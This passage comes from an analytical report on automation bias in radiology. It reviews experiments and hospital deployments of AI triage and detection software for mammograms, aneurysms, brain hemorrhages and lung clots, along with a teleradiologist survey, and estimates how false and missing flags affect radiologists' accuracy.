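By these estimates, very experienced readers followed the system much less often, but they lost nearly as much accuracy when it was wrong because they had more correct answers to lose. Experience may therefore have helped them mainly by making them better at reading mammograms, and only partly by making them harder to mislead.

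The estimates are rough. The right and wrong suggestions came with different mammograms, so any difference in difficulty would distort the estimates. Readers also probably defer more when they are unsure, rather than adopting suggestions at a fixed rate. But the paper's comparison includes no unaided reading, so it can't show how much accuracy each group lost.

Under the model, much of the deference also appears reasonable. The system was right on 70% of the last 40 mammograms, so an inexperienced reader who is right 49% of the time alone would do better by adopting every suggestion. At the rates of deference the model implies, inexperienced readers would have been right about 62% of the time, a gain of 12 or 13 points. Very experienced readers would have been right about 71% of the time, no better than alone.

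### How the early cases built trust

The readers in the Cologne experiment did not know that the system would be right only 70% of the time. If they could tell that its first ten suggestions were all correct, they had good reason to expect higher accuracy. Laplace's rule, a standard estimate for someone with no prior opinion, adds one success and one failure to the record. It gives an expected accuracy of 11/12, or 92%, after the ten correct suggestions, and 6/7, or 86%, after the five correct sample marks in Munich.

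The researchers chose the cases in both samples to create trust in the system, rather than at random. The readers had seen it make no mistakes, so following it looks less like a failure of reasoning.

In a hospital, by contrast, the first five flags from new triage software would usually include a false alarm. If half of the flags are correct, the chance that the first five are all correct is 1 in 32. If only one in ten is correct, as with the aneurysm software above, the chance is 1 in 100,000. Radiologists would then see many false alarms before they had reason to trust the software, so both experiments may overstate how often false flags mislead people in practice.

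By contrast, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) found in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* that participants reported less trust in the AI at the end of the study than at the start. The researchers gave 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers X-rays of arms and hands, along with output from an algorithm that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The section after next covers what teleradiologists do after repeated false alarms.

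Thomas Dratsch has suggested ways to prevent misplaced trust, including showing the probability of each output. In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, the software showed scores. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram on which six of ten readers marked something suspicious without AI. With AI, only two did, even though the software put three false marks on the image, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Readers may take a low score to mean that a mark is probably nothing, whereas a triage flag often doesn't show how confident the software is.

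Dratsch also told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. That may help someone who would otherwise accept a suggestion without looking. It seems less likely to help the LungIMPACT radiographers who went along with doubtful flags because they were accountable, or the Munich radiologists who feared being sued.

### Why experience protected some readers more than others

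The results may differ because experienced readers could check the aneurysm marks more easily. A neuroradiologist who follows a marked artery and sees that it loops back on itself can reject the mark with some confidence. The boundary between two BI-RADS categories is less definite, so a reader who would have chosen category 3 but sees the system suggest 4 may find nothing on the image that shows which is correct.

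Whether a wrong suggestion is too high or too low probably matters as well. In the Cologne experiment, the suggestions that were too high are the closest to a false flag, and more experienced readers followed them much less. On a measure of how far readers followed these suggestions, inexperienced readers scored 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2. Some of the very experienced readers' remaining errors presumably came from suggestions that were too low.

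The experienced readers in Taib's study showed the same pattern. They resisted false marks but missed many more of the cancers that the software left unmarked. Experience may protect readers better from false flags than from missing ones, because a false flag points them to something they can inspect and reject.

Doctors can gain this protection in less than 15 years. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents in Ankara 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For fourth- and fifth-year residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. Under the model used for the mammogram experiment, the junior group would have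 adopted 32% of the estimates and the senior group about 1%.

However, the cases were written reports, so a resident did not have to find a faint mass or decide whether its edge was irregular. The wrong estimates also differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, so they may have been easy to spot for anyone who understood the description. All the advanced residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging, and that practice may have helped them more than their extra years in medicine.

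Training in AI literacy may not replace that practice. In his review, Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors who had this training still followed wrong advice from a model.

### Anchoring, automation bias or reasonable deference

In a pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring and automation bias separately in the same 560 pairs of unaided and assisted tumour-cell estimates. The software was very accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest.

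To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true figure. They chose 25% because it is the minimum for a type of DNA test. In 38 cases, the 7% reported earlier, an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side when shown a wrong prediction from the software. In another 29 cases, a correct prediction moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

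By this count, following the software did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. This can happen because a large improvement far from the threshold changes no decision, while even a small error near it can change whether a patient's sample goes for testing.

The experiment measured anchoring by how much the expert's final estimate depended on the software's figure. In a statistical model, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the software's figure a weight of 0.44. Leaving out the model's small constant, an expert who first said 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would end at about 29%. If the true figure was 20%, this would count as automation bias. If the prediction was 28% instead, the expert would end at about 23%, which is still on the right side of the threshold and would not count. The software's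 figure has the same weight in both cases, so the two measures seem to capture mostly different consequences of the same tendency rather than distinct errors.

The weight of 0.44 reflects more than the software's influence. Suppose no expert had seen the software's figure, and the two human estimates and the software were equally accurate, with independent errors whose variance was a quarter of the variance in the true percentages. The same model would still give the software a weight of 0.44, because its figure helps to predict the truth and therefore the second estimate. Real experts repeat some of their own errors, so the weight without any influence would be lower, but probably not zero. A control group that made both estimates without the software would have shown how much lower.

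In 234 estimates, the software was further from the truth than the expert had been, yet its weight was still 0.30. This is better evidence because it is hard to explain by a shared tendency to get the answer right. Where the software was closer to the truth, its weight was 0.74. Experts seem to have recognised bad advice to some extent, but this comparison exaggerates how well, because an expert whose first estimate was unusually poor would tend to do better the second time even without help.

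Time pressure increased the software's influence. On half of the images in each round, experts decided while a ten-second countdown ran. They gave the software a weight of 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. There were 19 harmful reversals in each condition, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth with the countdown. A countdown only crudely imitates a long worklist, but the result is worrying for triage, which hospitals use when radiologists have more images than they can read at once.

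More experienced experts relied on the software less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its figure), reliance fell by 0.06 from each of the four experience bands to the next, or 0.18 between experts with less than five years' experience and those with more than 15. Average reliance was 0.51, so the software still had considerable influence on even the most experienced experts. Only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience, so the result for that group is uncertain.

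The residents' response to aneurysm marks could be either bias or reasonable deference, depending on how often the marks are right. Without the software, residents missed 31% of aneurysms and correctly cleared 81% of healthy patients. A resident's negative reading therefore multiplies the odds of an aneurysm by about 0.38 (0.31/0.81), while a neuroradiologist's multiplies them by 0.07. Roughly half of the marks in the experiment were correct. If exactly half are correct, a marked finding that a resident would have called normal still has a 28% chance of being an aneurysm, compared with 6% for one that a neuroradiologist would have called normal.

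A resident is sensible to stop being certain in that situation. If only one mark in ten is correct, the chances fall to about 4% and 0.8%, and a resident who recommends an MRI just as readily is giving the mark too much weight. The real chances are probably even lower, because the false marks were on structures that people also mistake for aneurysms.

Anchoring in the strict sense is harder to demonstrate, because neither the Munich nor the Cologne experiment varied whether readers saw the AI output before or after forming an opinion. In the Milan mammography experiment, readers followed wrong recommendations almost as often when the advice came after their first reading as when it came before. This suggests that the content of the advice matters more than its timing, although recording an opinion first at least shows when that opinion changes.

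### Four products on ordinary chest X-rays

All of these experiments included far more errors than a hospital would normally see. A 2026 study by Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich used 1,200 consecutive patients, which gave a more realistic mix of findings. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, five radiologists with one to six years of experience read the patients' 1,861 chest X-rays five times, once without AI and once with each of four commercial products. Sessions were 14 days apart, and the researchers randomised the order of the cases.

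None of the products consistently improved accuracy. For nodules and for fluid around the lungs, several combinations of radiologist and product were less accurate than the radiologist alone because they produced more false positives. With five radiologists, four products and five kinds of finding, there were 100 possible comparisons, so a few bad results would be expected by chance, but their concentration in two kinds of finding is stronger evidence of harm.

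Some of these false positives may have been real findings. The reference standard was the final clinical report, with CT results where available. If a product flagged a small nodule that the report had missed and the patient had no CT scan, its correct flag would count as a false positive.

Four of the five radiologists were more confident with AI, and three were faster, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case. With certain products, some also asked senior colleagues for help less often, even though senior colleagues seem best able to reject false marks. Rosbach's experts also became more confident with AI, and they relied on it more when they were more confident. A junior radiologist's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a flagged scan needs a second opinion.

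### From marks and categories to triage flags

The experiments with marks and categories gave readers more information than a basic triage flag does; a mark, for example, shows where to look. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists using AI spent more time looking at the areas it had marked and less at the rest of the breast. A worklist flag doesn't show a radiologist which artery to look at unless it comes with a preview image. Kim's experiment is therefore probably a better guide to aneurysm software with a preview than to software that only puts a coloured icon beside a patient's name.

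A false flag that gives no location could be either less or more harmful than one that marks a spot. Suppose that a clean scan has five ambiguous spots, and that a radiologist has a 2% chance of reporting each one as abnormal. The chance of at least one false report is then 9.6%. If a flag without a location doubles the chance of reporting each spot, the chance of at least one false report rises to 18.5%. If a mark doubles the chance for only one spot, the overall chance rises to 11.5%. But if the mark had a much stronger effect and raised the chance of reporting that spot to 20%, the overall chance would be 26%.

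A marked location also makes it easier for an expert to rule out a false alarm. A neuroradiologist can inspect a marked vessel loop and dismiss it, but has to search the whole scan before dismissing a flag that gives no location. The protection that experience seemed to offer in Munich may therefore be weaker for flags without a location. No experiment described here compares experienced and inexperienced readers on flags with and without a location.

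The basic effect probably transfers. In Bernstein's experiment, a bare "Abnormal" label increased false calls on chest X-rays by about 30 percentage points, about as much as a label with a box did. Rainey's radiographers also received a plain verdict of pathology or no pathology, but always after a heatmap of the same image, so the study did not isolate the verdict's effect.

The size of the effect is much less likely to transfer to hemorrhage flags. Cologne's readers could copy a suggested category into their answer, whereas a radiologist who accepts a hemorrhage flag still has to find something on the scan to describe as blood. An obvious absence of blood may also be easier to recognise than the boundary between two BI-RADS categories. But a false flag could still mislead a radiologist when the scan shows a streak that could be either blood or an artefact, and the radiologist may have only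 a few minutes to decide.

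## Radiologists' accuracy before and after hemorrhage triage in Alabama

*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) compared how accurately radiologists at the University of Alabama at Birmingham read head CTs with and without visible triage flags. The scans came from ordinary hospital work, whereas experiments can use scans chosen because the software gets them wrong.

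The department installed Aidoc's hemorrhage software before the study began. In phase 1, from 12 May to 30 June 2021, radiologists read the scans without its help. In phase 2, from 30 September to 4 December, a floating pop-up alerted them when the software flagged a possible bleed. According to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*, 24 neuroradiologists and emergency radiologists took part in phase 1 and 25 in phase 2.

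| | Phase 1, without flags | Phase 2, with flags |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 3,716 | 6,238 |
| Scans with a bleed | 735 (19.8%) | 1,368 (21.9%) |
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Share of reported bleeds that were real | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Missed bleeds | about 10 | about 15 |
| False reports of a bleed | about 7 | about 35 |

The last two rows are calculated from the percentages. Because Savage and colleagues tested five measures, they required a p-value below 0.01, and only the fall in specificity met that standard (p = 0.004). The paper's abstract says that 97.5% of the bleeds reported in phase 2 were real. AuntMinnie and Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage* give 99.7%, which would be an improvement over phase 1, but only 97.5% is consistent with the other figures.

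Savage and colleagues concluded that their results do not support using AI to detect hemorrhages. Jerome Avondo of Aidoc replied in *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* (Radiology Business) that such software is often a safety net for rare cases, so nobody should expect a large gain in accuracy over a few months. They disagree about whether flags help on average, not about the scans the software gets wrong.

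### What an unchanged total can hide

*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (Weissflog, Keller and colleagues, 2025) gives the software's own sensitivity in Alabama as 87.8%. This figure probably comes from phase 1, because the predictive values listed beside it match the share of bleeds in that phase. At that sensitivity, the software would have missed about 90 bleeds in phase 1. If it missed the same share in phase 2, about 167 of that phase's 1,368 bleeds had no flag.

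Suppose the researchers had found every bleed that the radiologists missed. The totals below match the sensitivity in each phase, but the split between flagged and unflagged bleeds is invented:

| | Bleeds | Missed without visible flags | Missed with visible flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 1,201 | 12 (1.0%) | 3 (0.2%) |
| Not flagged | 167 | 7 (4.2%) | 12 (7.2%) |
| All | 1,368 | 19 (1.4%) | 15 (1.1%) |

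In this example, radiologists miss 70% more of the unflagged bleeds once they can see the flags, but their overall sensitivity rises from 98.6% to 98.9%, as it did in Alabama. Under the break-even rule, this would be a gain, because nine patients benefit and five are harmed.

Reporting the unflagged bleeds separately would have helped, but there were too few of them to reliably detect a moderate rise in misses. If radiologists missed 4% of the 90 unflagged bleeds in phase 1, they would have had to miss about 15% of the 167 in phase 2 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

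The overall result is also less precise than it looks, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity runs from a fall of about 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.3. A fall of 0.7 points would mean missing seven more per 1,000 bleeds. If all seven were among the 122 or so that the software failed to flag, the miss rate on those would have risen by about six points. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than the interval suggests, because the calculation treats every scan as independent and some patients had several.

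A longer study could largely solve the sample size problem. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10% requires about 435 AI misses in each group, as calculated earlier. At the phase 2 rate, this hospital would have accumulated that many in just under six months.

Before-and-after studies have another problem that more scans would not solve, because things besides the flags can change between phases. Phase 2 took place in a different season, with a slightly different group of radiologists and a higher share of scans showing bleeds. Savage and colleagues found no significant difference in performance when they looked separately at first and follow-up scans, or at neuroradiologists and emergency radiologists. These checks make it less likely that a large shift in patients or staff explains the results, but each uses only part of the data and would easily miss a small shift.

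### Misses that counted as clean scans

How the researchers established the correct diagnosis matters even more than the sample size. According to Weissflog and colleagues, when the software and the radiologist's report agreed, the researchers accepted the shared answer. When they disagreed, a neuroradiologist re-read the scan without knowing either result, and two senior radiologists settled any remaining dispute. The researchers also re-read a random 10% of the scans on which the software and the report agreed.

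If a missing flag falsely reassures a radiologist and a bleed goes unreported, neither the software nor the report identifies the bleed. The study would count that miss as a correct reading unless the scan happened to be in the 10% sample. In the invented example, the sample would have revealed only one or two of the 12 misses on unflagged scans. So the 10 and 15 misses the study recorded must have been mostly bleeds that the software had flagged, and false reassurance could hardly have lowered the measured sensitivity.

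This also means that the 1.4% miss rate used earlier for very good readers is probably too low. In a Sydney study, *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a neuroradiologist re-read all 527 scans and found that the original reports had a sensitivity of only 88%. Part of the shortfall depended on what counts as a hemorrhage, since some of the disputed scans showed old fluid collections or tiny specks of blood inside a stroke. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed 200 randomly selected cases from 37 US practices that used Aidoc, and the AI-assisted readings had a sensitivity of 93.6%. The Alabama readers may have been better, but their figures would probably have fallen too if someone had re-read every scan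 they reported as clean.

If the software's sensitivity was the same in both phases, radiologists missed about 1.6% of flagged bleeds when they couldn't see the flags and 1.2% when they could, so even correct flags made almost no difference. Savage and colleagues suggested that these expert readers had little room to improve, and they criticised the pop-up for appearing outside the worklist. Some radiologists may not have looked at it. If so, phase 2 was a poor test of both whether visible flags help and whether missing flags do harm.

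### Where the extra false reports came from

The number of false reports of a bleed rose from about 2.3 to 7.2 per 1,000 clean scans. It is doubtful that false-positive flags caused the rise, because the study normally counted a bleed as real when the software and the radiologist's report agreed. A radiologist who accepted a false flag would therefore not usually have been counted as making a false report.

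Most of the recorded false reports must therefore have been on scans that the software had not flagged, so no pop-up could have pointed the radiologist towards a bleed. Working with the software might have made radiologists more suspicious in general, or the scans in phase 2 might have been more ambiguous. A few of the 35 could also have come from the 10% sample, and each of those would suggest about nine more accepted false flags among the scans that nobody re-read.

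Accepted false flags would also have inflated the number of recorded bleeds. Phase 2 had about 134 more recorded bleeds than expected from phase 1's rate. If all of these were accepted false flags, about 13 should have appeared in the 10% sample, so a change in the patients is the simpler explanation. The fall in specificity is still worth following up, but it is not good evidence that false flags misled anyone.

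(The count of 167 unflagged bleeds may be too high. Weissflog and colleagues report 447 disagreements between the software and the radiologists, while the software's error rates would have produced about 700 over both phases. It may have performed better in phase 2.)

### Forty-five unflagged bleeds in Moscow

*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya and colleagues, 2025) reports how radiologists read the bleeds that software missed. The study used a random sample of 3,409 head CTs from 67 medical organisations in Moscow, where three commercial products ran between April 2022 and December 2024.

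Of the 1,101 bleeds in the sample, the software missed 45 and radiologists missed 12, but they never missed the same one. The published counts also show that radiologists rejected all 293 of the software's false flags. Their four false-positive reports were all on scans that the software had classified as clean.

This looks like strong evidence against both false reassurance and automation bias, but only if the radiologists saw the software's results. They could open marked-up images and a written summary with a probability, but they did not have to, and the study did not record who did. Khoruzhaya and colleagues write that the radiologists had access to the AI results for the 12 bleeds they missed but, for unknown reasons, did not use them. If they left the results unopened on those scans, they may have done the same on many of the 45.

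A hospital can record whether radiologists view the AI output. *Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a health system that automatically searched for scans with a positive AI result, a negative report and AI output that the radiologist had not viewed. Among 12,412 CTs that the software had prioritised, the search found 46 such scans, and 26 of them contained a real missed finding. The search covered only flagged scans, so it could not detect cases where a negative AI result had falsely reassured the radiologist, but the same viewing records could show which radiologists had seen a negative result before they read a scan.

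Even if every Moscow radiologist had looked, 45 is a small number. If radiologists would miss a share *p* of such bleeds in the long run, their chance of catching all 45 is:

(1 − *p*)⁴⁵

The chance of a perfect score is still 5% when the true miss rate, *p*, is 6.4%, so a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. (This limit is one-sided; the usual two-sided 95% interval extends to 7.9%.) If the same radiologists would have missed 1% of these bleeds unaided, false reassurance could have raised their miss rate to 6% and the study might still have recorded no misses. The result for false flags is much more precise. By the same calculation, the radiologists' rejection of all 293 false flags is compatible with a true acceptance rate of no more than about 1%.

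Both results also depend on two experts who decided which scans contained a bleed. They could see the software's result and the radiologist's report. When these agreed, the experts may have been less likely to reach a different conclusion, which is the same anchoring that the study would need to rule out.

The software and the radiologists never missed the same bleed, which is a reason to take this seriously. Both tended to miss small bleeds, often on the surface of the brain or near bone, so their misses should have overlapped more than independent errors would. Independent errors would produce about half a shared miss on average, so finding none would not be surprising in that case. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, a 2026 comparison, found that the software missed six of the 12 bleeds that residents missed.

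Khoruzhaya and colleagues estimate that combining AI with radiologists could realistically raise sensitivity to between 99.7% and 100%. That seems optimistic, because the radiologists who missed the 12 bleeds already had access to software that had detected all of them. To get close to 100%, radiologists would have to look at every flag and act on the correct ones.

### How a perfect score can be guaranteed

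A recent aneurysm study shows how a reader can appear to catch everything that the software misses. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes 3,856 CT angiograms at Northwell Health, a New York health system, where radiologists read without seeing the AI results. The software found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists had not reported, an increase of 39%, so the radiologists had found about 141. Their reported sensitivity of 71.8% matches 141 out of about 196, the sum of 141 and 55, so the total appears to include only aneurysms that the radiologists or the software found.

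The study apparently counted only aneurysms that the radiologist or the software had found, so any that both missed would have been left out. The software missed about 30 of the counted aneurysms, and by definition the radiologists caught all of them, however carelessly they read. The Moscow experts did not use this definition, but if they rarely overruled two matching results, the effect would be much the same.

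The Northwell figures are still a useful baseline. Unaided radiologists missed about a third of the aneurysms the software detected, so showing them the flags could help far more there than in Alabama.

### Emboli in Dublin and trauma scans in France

*Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) is a before-and-after study from a Dublin hospital. The researchers looked for pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots in the lungs, on scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. From February 2023, a pop-up alerted a designated trainee to each suspected clot and showed its location on a map.

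Reports of incidental clots rose from 17 in 4,888 scans to 35 in 5,523. The software flagged 21 of the 35, processed another 11 without flagging them, and never processed the other three. Radiologists also rejected six false flags. That count is less informative than it seems, because O'Herlihy and colleagues treated the original report as correct. As in Chicago, they would not have counted an error when a radiologist accepted a false flag or when both the radiologist and the software missed a clot.

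With the software in use, radiologists reported 14 clots that it had not flagged, or 0.25% of scans. If the software would have flagged 60% of the 17 earlier clots, as it did later, radiologists had previously found about seven that it would have left unflagged, or 0.14% of scans. The increase is weak evidence against false reassurance, since the numbers are too small to rule out chance. O'Herlihy and colleagues suggest that having the software may have made radiologists examine the lung arteries more carefully.

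Radiologists also recommended a dedicated scan to confirm the clot in 57% of cases after the software arrived, compared with 29% before (p = 0.08). This resembles the Munich residents' extra MRIs, although an uncertain finding on a routine scan may well justify a dedicated one. Almost all of the increase in reported clots was in the smaller segmental arteries, where reports rose from four to 23. Since nobody independently re-read the images, some of these could have been incorrect flags that radiologists accepted.

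At a French emergency department, the software missed 11 bleeds and raised 46 false flags on 682 head CTs from trauma patients. According to *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, the final reports were wrong on three scans, all of which the software had read correctly, so the reports were correct on all 57 scans that the software got wrong. With only 11 missed bleeds, this result is compatible with final reports missing up to 24% of the bleeds that the software misses. The counts also include night scans, which residents had first read unaided. Carey, in *AI-driven triage alerts in the ED deemed 'effective safety net'*, reports the same counts as part of a larger study of three emergency radiology centres.

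Reports on other deployments give only overall results. Diagnostic Imaging reported no significant difference in radiologists' accuracy on suspected pulmonary embolisms at one centre between 503 patients whose scans were read without AI and 1,023 whose scans were read with it. It also reported that Savage and colleagues found a 16 percent gain in sensitivity for incidental clots. Like the hemorrhage results, these averages could hide an effect on unflagged scans.

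### Why deployments may show less bias than experiments

Taib's mammogram readers lost 32 percentage points of sensitivity on cancers the software missed, a far larger drop than any seen in the deployments. Part of the difference may be real, because radiologists who use a product every day learn where it fails. One of the Moscow products flagged about a quarter of clean scans, so anyone using it would learn within a week not to trust every flag. AuntMinnie's *Widget helps alleviate false-positive AI results for ICH* describes an emergency department where 243 of 632 flags were false, often because of unusual bright areas on the scan. The researchers suggested that knowing the common causes could help radiologists deal with such flags faster. The false positives illustrated in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* were also often easy to dismiss.

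Radiologists may also learn about the software's misses by finding bleeds it didn't flag. In Alabama, the 167 unflagged bleeds would have averaged about seven for each of the 25 radiologists in just over two months. A radiologist who has just reported an unflagged bleed has good reason not to treat the next missing flag as proof that a scan is clean. Cancer is much rarer in breast screening than bleeds are in a busy trauma centre, and a reader may learn of a missed tumour only much later, if at all. False reassurance could therefore be a bigger problem in breast screening.

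Easier findings are a weaker explanation, because software tends to miss small and subtle bleeds, and false reassurance matters most on those scans. Easy findings still help explain why radiologists do so well overall, since many bleeds are large or already known from an earlier scan.

Knowing that a real patient could die may make radiologists search an unflagged scan more carefully, but it may also make them go along with a doubtful flag, as some LungIMPACT radiographers did. None of these deployments measured either effect.

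Weak measurement probably explains more of the difference than any of these, at least for false reassurance. If the lack of a flag had raised the Alabama radiologists' miss rate on unflagged bleeds by 32 percentage points, as it did for Taib's readers, phase 2 would have had about 53 extra joint misses. Only about five of them would have fallen in the 10% sample. To find the rest, the researchers would have had to re-read roughly 4,600 scans in which both the software and the radiologist had found no bleed.

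## What teleradiologists say they do with hemorrhage flags

Del Gaizo and colleagues anonymously surveyed 65 radiologists about how the flags affect them. All had access to CINA, the hemorrhage software with the optional overlay, in their everyday work. They worked for a network that belongs to the US Department of Veterans Affairs, according to *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024). The radiologists rated 15 statements from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and some added comments. The survey paper doesn't give the number of radiologists invited, so people with strong feelings about the software may be overrepresented.

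### A triage flag used as a reading aid

CINA shows a worklist icon and a pop-up, as triage software usually does, but Del Gaizo and colleagues describe its role in this network as diagnostic support. Whether it helped prioritise scans depended on the setup. In three comments, respondents asked for positive scans to be prioritised or sent to particular radiologists, which suggests that the software did little triage for them.

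In its 2022 letter about stroke software, the FDA worried that providers might not know what the product was for. Here the practice itself made the overlay part of the reading, so a triage label is a poor guide to how a hospital will use the software. It is also hard to argue that a flag changes only the order of reading in a network where it may not have changed the order much.

### What the radiologists said

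The table gives the number who agreed or strongly agreed with each statement, in shortened wording.

| Statement | All 65 | 23 neuroradiologists | 42 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| I scrutinise a scan less after a negative AI result | 4 (6.2%) | 0 | 4 (9.5%) |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 2 (3.1%) | 0 | 2 (4.8%) |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 33 (50.8%) | 11 (47.8%) | 22 (52.4%) |
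| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess my decisions | 20 (30.8%) | 4 (17.4%) | 16 (38.1%) |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 21 (32.3%) | 6 (26.1%) | 15 (35.7%) |
| False alarms are acceptably rare | 12 (18.5%) | 4 (17.4%) | 8 (19.0%) |
| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 23 (35.4%) | 7 (30.4%) | 16 (38.1%) |
| Time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 22 (33.8%) | 12 (52.2%) | 10 (23.8%) |

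Radiologists can be influenced by a flag that they don't trust. Hardly anyone reports relaxing after a negative result or believing the software over their own eyes (first two rows). But twenty said that false alarms made them second-guess themselves, and at least 18 of these did not say they trusted the AI in a disagreement. Nor did at least 21 of the 23 who thought the AI protected them from overlooking a bleed. They may treat a flag as a reason to look again, which is sensible, but then the answers about trust are a poor measure of how much the flag affects the reading.

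About a third felt legally exposed when overriding the AI, but the survey didn't ask whether anyone had changed a report for that reason.

Neuroradiologists were more likely to say that false alarms took up more time than the software was worth (p = 0.03). Del Gaizo and colleagues had chosen this as their main statement in advance, which makes the result a little more credible. Still, if one fewer neuroradiologist had agreed, the p-value would have been about 0.06. No other difference between the groups was close to significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Neuroradiologists were less likely to report second-guessing, which fits the Munich aneurysm experiment, where false marks misled residents more than specialists. But a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.10 before correction).

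### When four flags in five are false

The complaints about false alarms are well founded. The network's earlier evaluation, *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024), covered 61,704 head CTs from January 2023 to February 2024. The software falsely flagged 4,464 of the 56,745 scans on which radiologists reported no bleed, a false-positive rate of 7.9%. It correctly flagged 1,192 bleeds and missed 384. Only 21% of its flags were correct, because 2.7% of the scans showed a bleed.

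A radiologist reading 100 of these scans would see about ten flags, two of them correct. After seeing that most flags are wrong, radiologists can start to give all of them too little weight, including the correct ones. This is called undertrust, and it is the opposite of automation bias.

Only 32.3% of survey respondents agreed that the software correctly identified most bleeds, although it had flagged 76% of them in the evaluation. Some respondents may have taken "most" to mean "nearly all", and others may have been neutral. But a radiologist who spends the week dismissing false alarms could easily come away with a lower opinion of the software's sensitivity, which is separate from its false-alarm rate.

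Discounting flags completely would be a mistake even here, because a flag raises the chance of a bleed from 2.7% to 21%, and the absence of one lowers it to 0.7%. Respondents blamed many false alarms on harmless calcification along the falx, the fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain, where a thin layer of blood can also lie. A radiologist who has dismissed 20 flags there may dismiss a real bleed after a glance.

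Undertrust is probably less dangerous than false reassurance, though. If radiologists ignore every flag, patients lose the benefit of the correct ones, but the readings are no worse than without the software. They would be worse only if radiologists started to treat a flag as a sign that the suspicious spot is harmless.

That lost benefit can be considerable. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, both radiologists missed eight of the 176 confirmed bleeds, and the software detected all eight.

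False alarms make up a smaller share of flags where bleeds are more common. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,315 head CTs from a British teleradiology company whose radiologists saw both a worklist flag and an overlay. Of the software's 165 flags, 69 (42%) were false, most often because of patient movement, a tumour or calcification. Bleeds were present on 8.5% of the scans. At that prevalence, the share of CINA's flags that are false would fall from 79% to about 53% with the same software, so patient mix accounts for most of the difference between the two networks.

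The British auditors also compared each scan with the original report and raised a discrepancy when they disagreed with the report. Pettet and colleagues left these discrepancies out of the analysis, but they would be worth examining because they could show whether radiologists had accepted false flags or missed bleeds that had not been flagged.

*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, advises departments to check local predictive values and use them in teaching radiologists, because these values affect how users engage with the software. It also suggests counting flagged scans whose reports do not mention the finding. In the Veterans Affairs network, that count would be 4,464, and someone would then have to check which flags were right. Weissflog and colleagues report that two senior radiologists cross-referenced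 the AI outputs, but the evaluation treated the radiologist's report as correct, so a true flag that the radiologist wrongly dismissed could count as a false alarm.

### Why asking is not enough

Radiologists can answer the survey honestly and still be wrong about how they read scans, just as some of the mammogram readers in Alberdi's study did not notice that their software had become much worse.

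Respondents also have reason not to admit to careless reading, even anonymously. The survey did not measure what they did, so their answers cannot be compared with their radiology reports.

Four of the 65 radiologists admitted to less scrutiny. If those four missed 32 percentage points more of the unflagged bleeds, the loss that Taib and colleagues measured on mammograms, and the other 61 were unaffected, the average miss rate would rise by two points, assuming all 65 read equal numbers of scans. The average would rise by the same amount if every radiologist missed two points more without noticing, but then none of them would agree with the survey statement. In this network, either scenario would mean roughly eight more missed bleeds over the 14 months of the evaluation.

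Averages can also hide one reader who trusts the AI too much. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes that they believed came from an AI. On 12 X-rays with a tumour but no box, one radiologist found eight tumours without the AI display and only two with it. The other two did slightly better with the display. On 12 clean X-rays with a false box, the first radiologist was right on seven without the box and only two with it. These results are limited because everyone did the boxed session first and 12 X-rays is a small sample. Still, a survey of these three radiologists could have missed the problem if the affected one was unaware of it.

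### What viewing records can add

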